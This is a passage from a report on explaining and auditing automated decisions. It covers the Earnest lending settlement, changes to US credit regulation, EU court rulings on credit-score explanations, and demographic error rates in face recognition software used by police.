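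This model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen, not a black box. Anyone at Earnest could have seen that it used the college's default rate, but the office alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. A refused applicant could have learned from an accurate notice that the college's default rate was a reason for the refusal, but the notice would not have shown the racial pattern. Applicants who accepted a loan at a higher interest rate would have received no such notice.

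The office also alleged that one of Earnest's rules created a risk of discrimination by national origin. The rule automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and did not have a green card, which gives permanent residence. Earnest applied it at the first stage of screening, before considering whether the person could repay, and kept it until June 2023. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic refusal, so a correct notice would have shown applicants that they were refused because of their immigration status, without any need for statistics.

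The notices were also faulty, according to the office. Employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors, such as the cohort default rate and the college's rank, even though the models used them. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, the application went to an employee, who couldn't see why the credit model had refused it and had to infer the reason.

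A false reason is worse than a missing one, because an applicant who reads "length of credit history" cannot know that the real reason was the college and may spend years trying to fix the wrong thing. Someone could discover the fault only by comparing the notices with the company's own records, as the attorney general's office was able to do.

The records also showed that until 2018, Earnest's staff could use their own judgment to overrule the model on both approval and price, for example by giving a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce decisions made in the refinancing business. An accurate explanation of that later model's inputs could still have left out that the model was copying earlier arbitrary choices.

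### Federal law in December 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB announced in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A lender could not excuse itself by saying that its technology was too complicated to understand. In a footnote, the CFPB also warned that reasons taken from an approximate, or surrogate, model might not be accurate enough. A lender can avoid this objection by calculating Shapley values on the real model, but it still faces the problem of choosing a comparison group.

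Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and addressed the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusing a loan. Under the circular, a lender cannot rely on the checklist when none of its reasons is accurate or specific (CFPB, 2023). Earnest's drop-down menu is a good example of the practice the circular was meant to stop.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that guidance going beyond the law is invalid and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden on companies.

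The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. The withdrawn circulars interpreted that existing duty. Their withdrawal removed a clear statement of how it applies to machine learning, including the warning about approximate explanations. A lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate model can now argue more easily that they are good enough, but an applicant could still reply that they don't describe the factors the lender actually used.

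The CFPB went much further on disparate impact, which Regulation B had covered since 1977 through an "effects test". Its final rule of April 2026 removed the test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact at all. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), written by consumer lawyers, argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority, and traces it to an April 2025 presidential order against disparate impact across the government.

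The rule has been in force since July, despite the lawsuit against it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the Act.

If they do, the Act will still entitle a refused borrower to reasons, but it will no longer support a claim based on unequal results alone. Upstart's approval gap and the racial effect of Earnest's default-rate input were both findings of unequal results, and a notice of reasons would not have revealed either. The dispute between Upstart and its monitor would also lose most of its legal force, except for home loans, which the Fair Housing Act covers separately. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lend on particular terms to groups that have had difficulty getting credit. Upstart had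 proposed such a program as another way to reduce its disparities.

### What states can still require

State attorneys general can enforce federal lending law as well as state law. The CFPB withdrew an interpretive rule on this power in May 2025, but the power comes from an act of Congress. States also have general consumer protection laws, and Massachusetts has relied on these instead of passing a law specific to AI in lending. In an April 2024 advisory, its attorney general said that existing state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

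In the Earnest settlement, the office treated both the inaccurate notices and the use of the cohort default rate as unfair and deceptive practices under state law. Hudson Cook's *No AI Law?*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the office examined every automated stage that affected who could go on with an application, not only the final decision. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the case as one of several in which states have acted as federal enforcement shrinks.

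Part of the Massachusetts case depended on federal law, because the state alleged that Earnest's use of the default rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and therefore the state's consumer protection law. If courts accept the CFPB's new reading, a state could no longer base a disparate-impact claim on the federal act and would have to argue that the practice was unfair under its own law. The allegation about false reasons would be unaffected because it did not depend on disparate impact.

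The settlement bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank, and from automatically refusing applicants without a green card. The company must test its models every year for unfair outcomes, keep records of its lending decisions for four years, and have ways to check that each reason on each notice is accurate. The settlement also requires "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting". Regulation B has no such requirement and lets other lenders use a model that nobody can follow, provided they can work out the true reasons for each refusal.

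## Credit scores before the EU's highest court

In the United States, lending laws require lenders to give refused borrowers reasons. In the European Union, the argument over explanations has mostly concerned a personal data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers phone companies and landlords as well as banks, but it does not plainly state that rejected customers are entitled to the reasons. Two women whom companies had turned down after credit checks brought the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

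### The wording that scholars fought over

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

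That list doesn't include an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, under which people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

Article 15, the other important provision, lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for what a company must tell people when it first obtains their data.

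Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the law would "effectively" create a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that no such right existed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company is only just collecting someone's data and has made no decision yet, so "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general, and the same words in Article 15 should mean the same thing. On this reading, a refused borrower could learn that a lender's model considers income and past debts, but not why it had refused the loan.

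The argument from the recital was strong, but the one from timing was weaker because people can make an Article 15 request after a decision, when there is a particular result to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles also objected that information is hardly "meaningful" if the person can't use it to contest anything.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) doubted that a right to an explanation would help people much, since few have the time or expertise to act on an explanation. They wanted the law to aim for better decisions instead.

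### SCHUFA and the missing decision

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany and sells credit scores to banks, shops and phone companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

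OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court answered yes in December 2023. Its judgment, the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), works through the three conditions in Article 22:

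- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court's main practical reason was that the narrower reading could have left OQ without an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank would be unable to, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision, which put the duty to explain on the company that had the information.

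Whether the judgment applies depends on how heavily lenders rely on scores. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings on that reliance and didn't say how strong it must be. Lenders and scoring companies therefore have an incentive to describe the score as one factor among several. If that description is true, the score isn't a decision under Article 22, and the scoring company doesn't owe the fuller explanation.

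The ruling also put the legality of SCHUFA's business in doubt, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies. German law had a section on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was a valid exception, partly because the section regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

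In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) recounts. But the Vienna city administration, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had already told her enough. She challenged this, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

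The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The Court reasoned that the right exists to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22, which they can't do without knowing how the company reached them. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

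A company therefore can't satisfy Article 15 by sending a complex formula, or a description of every step, that the customer can't follow. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, but it does have to explain the model, however complex, so the answer that the Washington teachers got about their scores wouldn't be enough.

The words "actually applied" matter to someone in CK's position. A general account of credit scoring would not have told her why she had failed the check despite a good score. Perhaps the phone company had received a different score, or some of the data were wrong. An account of what happened to her own data would have helped her find out, which makes hers one of the clearest cases for individual explanations. That account would not have shown how often the agency's check failed people who would have paid their bills.

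The judgment largely settled the scholars' dispute. Goodman and Flaxman were correct that people can demand an explanation of a particular result, although the Court based this right on the binding text of Article 15 and used the recital only to support that reading. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that the right would be narrow, because it still applies only to fully automated decisions with serious effects.

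### Trade secrets in credit scoring

SCHUFA's refusal to disclose its weights to OQ was in line with the prevailing view in Germany. Under that view, which Blasek (2025) sets out in conference slides, trade secrecy protected the weights and comparison groups and outweighed people's interest in transparency. Austrian law had a general exception to the right of access where disclosure would endanger trade secrets.

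The CJEU rejected blanket exceptions of this kind in CK's case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. According to the website datenschutz notizen, this part of the ruling makes the Austrian exception unlawful.

The company can no longer withhold information simply by calling it secret. A court or other authority gets to see it, but the customer may not. If a court examines the weights in private and decides to withhold them, the customer has to trust that the judge understood them. Outside review protects people better than SCHUFA's old practice did, but it relies on authorities having the expertise to judge a statistical model. O'Shaughnessy doubted that Colorado's insurance regulator had that expertise.

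### Counterfactual explanations and the lender's choice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had already proposed, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, that companies give people counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision without disclosing the model. They still maintained that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but argued that counterfactual explanations could help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

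Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every €1,000 of income and 4 for every year in their current job, subtracts 5 for every €1,000 of card debt, and requires 50 points. An applicant earns €30,000, has been in the same job for two years and owes €6,000 on credit cards. The score is 60 + 8 − 30, or 38, so the lender refuses the loan. One counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of €36,000.

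To find such a statement for a model of any kind, a computer searches for an alternative set of details, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score the model would give to the alternative details, y is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the alternative and the applicant's real details, x. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes changing the details too much. The computer increases λ until the score is close enough to the target.

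Changes in euros and years must be put on a common scale before they can be added into one distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person, measured as the median distance from the median. For this typical variation, the table uses assumed values of €10,000 for income and four years for time in a job, and two alternative values for card debt.

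| Change that would reverse the refusal | Distance if debts vary by €3,000 | Distance if debts vary by €6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €36,000 instead of €30,000 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Card debt of €3,600 instead of €6,000 | 0.80 | **0.40** |
| Five years in the job instead of two | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each of the three changes adds 12 points, so all three statements are true. The computer would report the income in the first case and the debt in the second, even though the applicant and the scoring formula are the same. The lender chooses the group of people used to calculate the typical variation, so it can influence which reason the applicant sees. It could also pick the statement it prefers. A lender that would rather not draw attention to its use of postcodes could give everyone the statement about income, and applicants could not tell that anything was missing.

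Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. This helps our applicant, who could probably pay off €2,400 of debt sooner than get a 20 percent pay rise. But the more counterfactuals a lender gives, the more it discloses about its model. Anyone can work out from the table that €1,000 of income counts as much as €400 of debt or half a year in a job. These are relative weights, the kind of information SCHUFA refused to give OQ.

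Changes in real life also rarely come one at a time. If the applicant gets the €36,000 by moving to a new employer, their time in the job falls to zero and their score is 72 − 30 + 0, or 42. The lender would refuse the loan again, even though the applicant had done what the explanation seemed to suggest.

In CK's case, the CJEU accepted that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. It didn't say how many changes to the data a company must describe or who should choose them.

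### SCHUFA's new score and the new German law

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100. In effect, it replaced a model that needed explaining with a simpler one whose calculation consumers are supposed to be able to follow. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls the new score one of the most significant recent changes to consumer credit scoring in Germany.

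Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that in September the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found SCHUFA was still using other models besides the simple score. Some were more complex, and one produced a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it was less transparent than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Still, a consumer applying for a mortgage may be assessed with a different score from the one the 12 criteria explain.

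The CJEU's ruling led the Bundestag, the German parliament, to replace the doubtful section on scoring in April 2026. The new one, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November. It authorises automated scoring as an exception to Article 22, but regulates which kinds of data companies may use and adds duties to inform people.

Six days later, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, published its interpretation, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). The authorities consider section 37a only an exception to the ban, so a company also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for using the data. They also say that a company relying on its legitimate interests should take the section's lists of data into account even if its scores don't feed into automated decisions. Companies therefore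 gain less by claiming that a score is only one factor among several.

Section 37a was part of a larger act that implements a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, as iff's *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) describes. The directive entitles applicants to a clear explanation from the lender itself if it used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. For loans, this may be more useful than the GDPR, though it wouldn't have helped CK with her phone contract. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation.

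These rights do not show how often credit records are wrong. In May, opposition members of parliament asked the government how many entries held by credit agencies were incorrect or unlawful. The government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it had no information and referred them to the state authorities.

### Four cases that go back to Dresden

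German courts have not yet settled how much a scoring company has to explain. In 2025 one regional court held that a credit agency must disclose which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight, and that it could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, was more cautious when it ruled on four claims against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026.

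One claimant had received a letter in October 2023 with a table of every score SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous year. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that SCHUFA's estimate of the chance that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in answers to the same bank. The letter didn't explain the variation, so he had no means of making sense of the scores.

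The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimants more. The Federal Court of Justice overturned its judgments and sent all four cases back. It held that SCHUFA must give the fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract, and that the claimant has to prove this. But the courts will presume that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company that turned the person down soon afterwards. If a claimant is entitled to the fuller explanation, a letter like the one from 2023 isn't enough.

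Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, presented the outcome as a victory for the data collectors, while Pfitzer stressed the lighter burden of proof. Both descriptions are fair, because SCHUFA won the appeal but a person with a recent refusal now has a better chance of getting an explanation. Someone who wants to understand a low score before applying has no right to one under the GDPR. The Dresden court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

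### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a lender that relies on this exception has to answer the objection that automation wasn't necessary because its staff could have reviewed the application.

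The change would make automated scoring easier to justify, but people would keep the right to contest a decision and to receive meaningful information about its logic. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals tabled by members of the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They must now reach a compromise with the Parliament. Until they do, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as the CJEU interpreted it in OQ's case.

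## Unequal error rates in face recognition

A lender can explain a credit score using inputs the borrower understands, such as income and debts, but face recognition software works with numbers that even its makers can't interpret. Researchers found the software's best-known fault, unequal error rates, by running it on photographs of people whose identity or sex they already knew and counting the mistakes.

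### From a photograph to a match

The software uses a neural network to convert each photograph into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people don't. No single number corresponds to a facial measurement such as the width of the nose.

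To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates. One common method multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the results. Suppose templates had only three numbers, and a picture from a security camera had the template (0.6, 0.8, 0). A police photograph with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0, or 0.96. Another with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. If the threshold were 0.9, the software would report the first as a match and reject the second.

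The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts as matches. Raising the similarity threshold for a match lowers this rate but makes the software miss more true matches. The same threshold usually applies to everyone, so if the network gives the women of one ethnic group similar templates, the software will wrongly match them with each other more often than it wrongly matches other people.

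Companies sell three kinds of product that people tend to lump together:

- Classification guesses something about a face, such as the person's sex or age, without identifying anyone.
- Verification checks a face against one stored image, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.
- Identification searches a whole list of faces for possible matches. *Police use of facial recognition*, a British government guide, explains that this is how the police use the technology.

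The chance of a false match grows with the size of the list searched. If the false match rate is f and the list contains N other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a rate of one in a million and a list of 180,000, the chance is about 16 percent. For a group whose rate is ten times higher, it is 83 percent. In a list of 19 million, at least one false match is almost certain for both groups. The formula simplifies by treating every comparison as independent. Still, a rate that is acceptable for unlocking a phone can be far too high for a police search.

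### Gender Shades and the companies' replies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made unequal error famous, tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two standard sets of test images and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin. A program could do well on such tests while failing badly on people with darker skin.

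They therefore built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified, and the result for darker-skinned women in a retest the following year.

| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
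|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Tossing a coin would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 34.7 percent is very poor. Reporting results only for all women or all darker-skinned people would have hidden much of the problem. Face++, for example, did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality. They did this to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments might explain the gap.

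Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini carried out the retest in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, which had improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women in its own test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. They also tested programs from two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent. These error rates suggest that publicity had pushed the first three companies to fix their products.

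Amazon replied that the test had used an outdated version, and that a program's accuracy at guessing someone's sex does not show how accurately it can identify them. The second point is correct, because a program could get the sex of every darker-skinned woman wrong and still tell the women apart perfectly. *Gender Shades* is therefore weak evidence about police searches, although people often cite it as if it had tested them.

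### NIST's tests of identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published better evidence in December 2019 in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from police records, visa and immigration files, and border crossings. Amazon had not submitted its algorithm.

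Most of the algorithms NIST tested had unequal error rates. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Women generally had more false matches than men. The rate of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the training data may explain part of the difference, but NIST lacked the data to establish the cause.

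Error rates can differ by a factor of 100 even when errors are rare. One false match in 10,000 comparisons is a hundred times the rate of one in a million, but neither would trouble many phone owners. The variation between algorithms also matters to a buyer. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST identified six suppliers of search algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but it is right that unequal error rates aren't inevitable.

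The 2019 figures describe software that is now at least seven years old. In slides on NIST's later tests, the agency's Patrick Grother charts the share of true matches that one Denver company's algorithms missed between 2017 and 2026, with the false match rate fixed at one in a million. He describes the gains in accuracy across the field as broad and durable, but warns that users may keep running old algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page the agency updates as it tests new products, summarises how each algorithm's false matches and missed matches vary with age, sex and race. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed by September 2026 but demographic disparities persisted. The 2019 ratios don't measure the error rates of current products, but a police force may not be using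 a current product.

### South Wales Police and the vendor's secret data

In 2017 South Wales Police began testing live face recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, took the force to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled partly in his favour. In its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, stresses that the court accepted that the police had a legal framework for using the technology, but concedes that the force had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality laws in two pilots.

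The equality ruling concerned public bodies' duty to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An expert witness for Bridges said he could not judge whether the software was biased without knowing what faces its makers had trained it on, and the manufacturer would not disclose this because it was commercially confidential. The court thought the manufacturer's position understandable but held that it did not relieve the police force of its duty.

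The force had figures on the sex and race of people the system had wrongly flagged, but it couldn't turn them into error rates because the system automatically deleted the data of everyone who hadn't triggered an alert. Ten false alerts for women and ten for men would mean equal error rates if half the passers-by were women, but not if only a quarter were. The police also argued that an officer always checked an alert before acting on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

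The judges found that the police hadn't tried to find out whether the software was biased, which they could have done without the secret training data. The court did not find that the software was biased. A few years later, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the manufacturer's software for the police by photographing volunteers and counting the errors. At the threshold the police used, it found no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity.

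### The tool that searches 19 million police photographs

The laboratory's next test, of retrospective face recognition, had a much worse result. British police use this method to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with photographs taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The software, made by Cognitec, produces a candidate list of the most similar faces it found, whether or not the person the police want is in the database.

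The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, describes a test with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among nearly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 of the searches, the database also contained another picture of the volunteer. In the other 3,914 it didn't, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a mistake. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that produced such a mistake.

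| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **True matches found, all groups** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

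At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false positives almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is based on a rounded figure of 0.1 percent and on only 60 Black women, so it could easily have been half or double, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.7, most searches for Black women produced false positives, so the lower ratio of about five is not an improvement. The false positive rate at 0.8 was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2 percent) than for those over 41 (0.1 percent).

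A threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives but created another inequality. The software then found 98 percent of the true matches for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. A missed match may let an offender escape, but it doesn't make an innocent person a suspect.

A database search puts innocent people with photographs on file at risk, rather than the person in the crime scene picture. Most false candidates resemble that person in sex and ethnicity, so the demographic makeup of false candidates depends heavily on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this makeup for searches that matched the profile of people arrested. Black women were about 1 percent of those arrested, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would have made up 9 percent of the top false candidates. White men were 69 percent of those arrested and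 would have made up 29 percent. These estimates probably overstate the imbalance, because Black women were a sixth of the test database and are surely a much smaller part of the real one.

In other respects the test was easier than real police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well posed. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so the software has many more chances to find a wrong face that scores above the threshold.

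The laboratory ran the searches in batches and counted the results, so it didn't need to know how Cognitec's network compares faces. A woman who asked why she was on a candidate list could have received an accurate explanation, such as that her photograph scored 0.82 and the threshold was 0.8, without learning that women like her were on such lists by mistake far more often than white men. Some researchers have tried explaining results with a picture that highlights the parts of the face that contributed most to the score, but that too would describe only one comparison.

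### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

The test results stayed out of public view for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent.

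The fall is hard to interpret. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 would have lost only about 2 percent of the true matches. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the leads the police lost must have been false. But police pictures are often blurred or badly lit, and true matches for those probably score much lower than they do for the volunteers, so forces may also have lost many genuine suspects. To find out, the police would have had to record how many leads at each threshold identified the right person.

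The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters what threshold the police use now. The Home Office said the software found a true match in over 99 percent of the laboratory's searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

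Its main defence was that a trained operator and then an investigator look at every potential match, and that officers must find other evidence before they act. The laboratory didn't test these checks. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

The secrecy annoyed people who oversee the police. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), from the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that the ICO had not heard about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, wrote in a statement for their association, the APCC, that the tool seemed to have gone into use without adequate safeguards.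 At 25,000 searches a month, forces would have run more than 300,000 searches between the first warning and publication. A table of error rates was all the explanation the police needed to reduce the bias, but they chose not to because they wanted to keep the leads.

### The replacement software

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police use a version released in 2020, and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since. Grother warned about this risk of using old algorithms. The Home Office decided to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia.

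The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm made no mistakes on the same photographs when the threshold was between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scoring scale. The highest score for two different people was 3,051, and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Idemia supplied a program that the laboratory could run to encode faces and search for them. The laboratory didn't have to diagnose what was wrong with the old network to find a better one.

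In November 2026 the Home Office described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The claim of accuracy is fair, but the claim of no bias needs qualifying. The laboratory chose the perfect range after seeing the scores, and blurred pictures or a much larger database could close the gap between the two sets of scores. Some differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the algorithm found 97.4 percent of the true matches for Asian volunteers and 92.5 percent for Black volunteers. The sample was also small, and if none of 60 Black women has a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. These limits don't make the old software preferable, but the police should repeat the test on the kind of pictures they use.

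The Home Office had planned to test the replacement in early 2026, and now says that police forces will be able to introduce it from 2027.

### Live face recognition in 2026

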